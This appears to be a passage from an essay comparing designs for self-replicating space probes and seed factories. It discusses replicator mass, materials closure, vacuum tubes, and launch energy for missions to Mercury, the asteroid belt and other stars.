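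Such a fleet, like a lunar factory that imports the parts it cannot make, needs more supplies from home as it grows, so copying can reduce the launched mass by a factor of 3.3 at most. Within the solar system, the Earth could send more chips. At another star, new supplies would take decades to arrive, so an interstellar probe must be able to make nearly all of its own parts. It also needs a source of power other than sunlight for the journey, because sunlight falls from nearly 1,400 watts per square metre near the Earth to 50 near Jupiter. Nuclear fuel is scarce in asteroids.

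Ellery prefers large probes. His 2025 paper mentions George Church's proposal for probes of around a picogram (a trillionth of a gram), pushed by light on graphene sails, but calls large self-replicating machines more feasible with humanity's immediate abilities. The earlier paper accepts that molecular machines might copy themselves, then sets them aside. The main reason is closure: Ellery wants a short list of materials that asteroids can supply. He proposes vacuum tubes instead of microchips because tubes need fewer materials and less exacting conditions. But tubes are bulky, and so are the machines that extract and shape metal. His team has 3D-printed much of an electric motor but had not yet printed a vacuum tube when the paper appeared.

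| Design | Mass of the replicator | What it makes for itself | Reason for its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 443 tons | Everything, including fuel | Room for a complete seed factory |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 30 grams | Everything | Cheap launch, by analogy with seeds |
| Osmanov | Under a millionth of a gram | Everything, from gas | Faster copying in flight |
| Borgue and Hein | Under 100 kg | About 70% | Less equipment to copy |
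| Ellery | No figure | Everything | Simple materials and tools |

Borgue, Hein and Ellery write about human engineers. A superintelligence might make chips in a much smaller plant, which would remove one of Ellery's reasons for a large machine. Ellery also shows how the replicator and the ship can differ in size. If one unit can build one module of a large engine, a growing population of units can build an engine of any size.

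### Travel inside one planetary system

Work on Mercury doesn't involve the speeds at which a tiny payload is an advantage. Smith gives a speed change of 12.6 kilometres a second for reaching orbit there. To achieve that, a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen would have to start at about 18 times its final mass, so a 500-ton seed would need about 9,000 tons at departure, plus fuel for landing. That is a heavy load for today's space industry, but a builder would have to send it only once, and it would be a minute fraction of the mass of the planet to be dismantled.

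After that, the seed's weight affects only the first stage of growth. A 30-gram seed might need two extra years, which would be a substantial delay for a builder that hoped to finish in 31. The interstellar calculation also doesn't show which machines should dig or refine, since those can be made on site instead of being sent between stars.

Mining the asteroid belt is closer to the interstellar case, because the builder has many separate destinations and may want a seed at each. Excluding fuel and losses, sending a 500-ton seed to each of a million asteroids at 5 kilometres a second would still take only about 6 × 10¹⁸ joules, roughly four days of humanity's present energy use. Making the million seeds would be much harder than moving them, unless the first few asteroids supplied the seeds for the rest.
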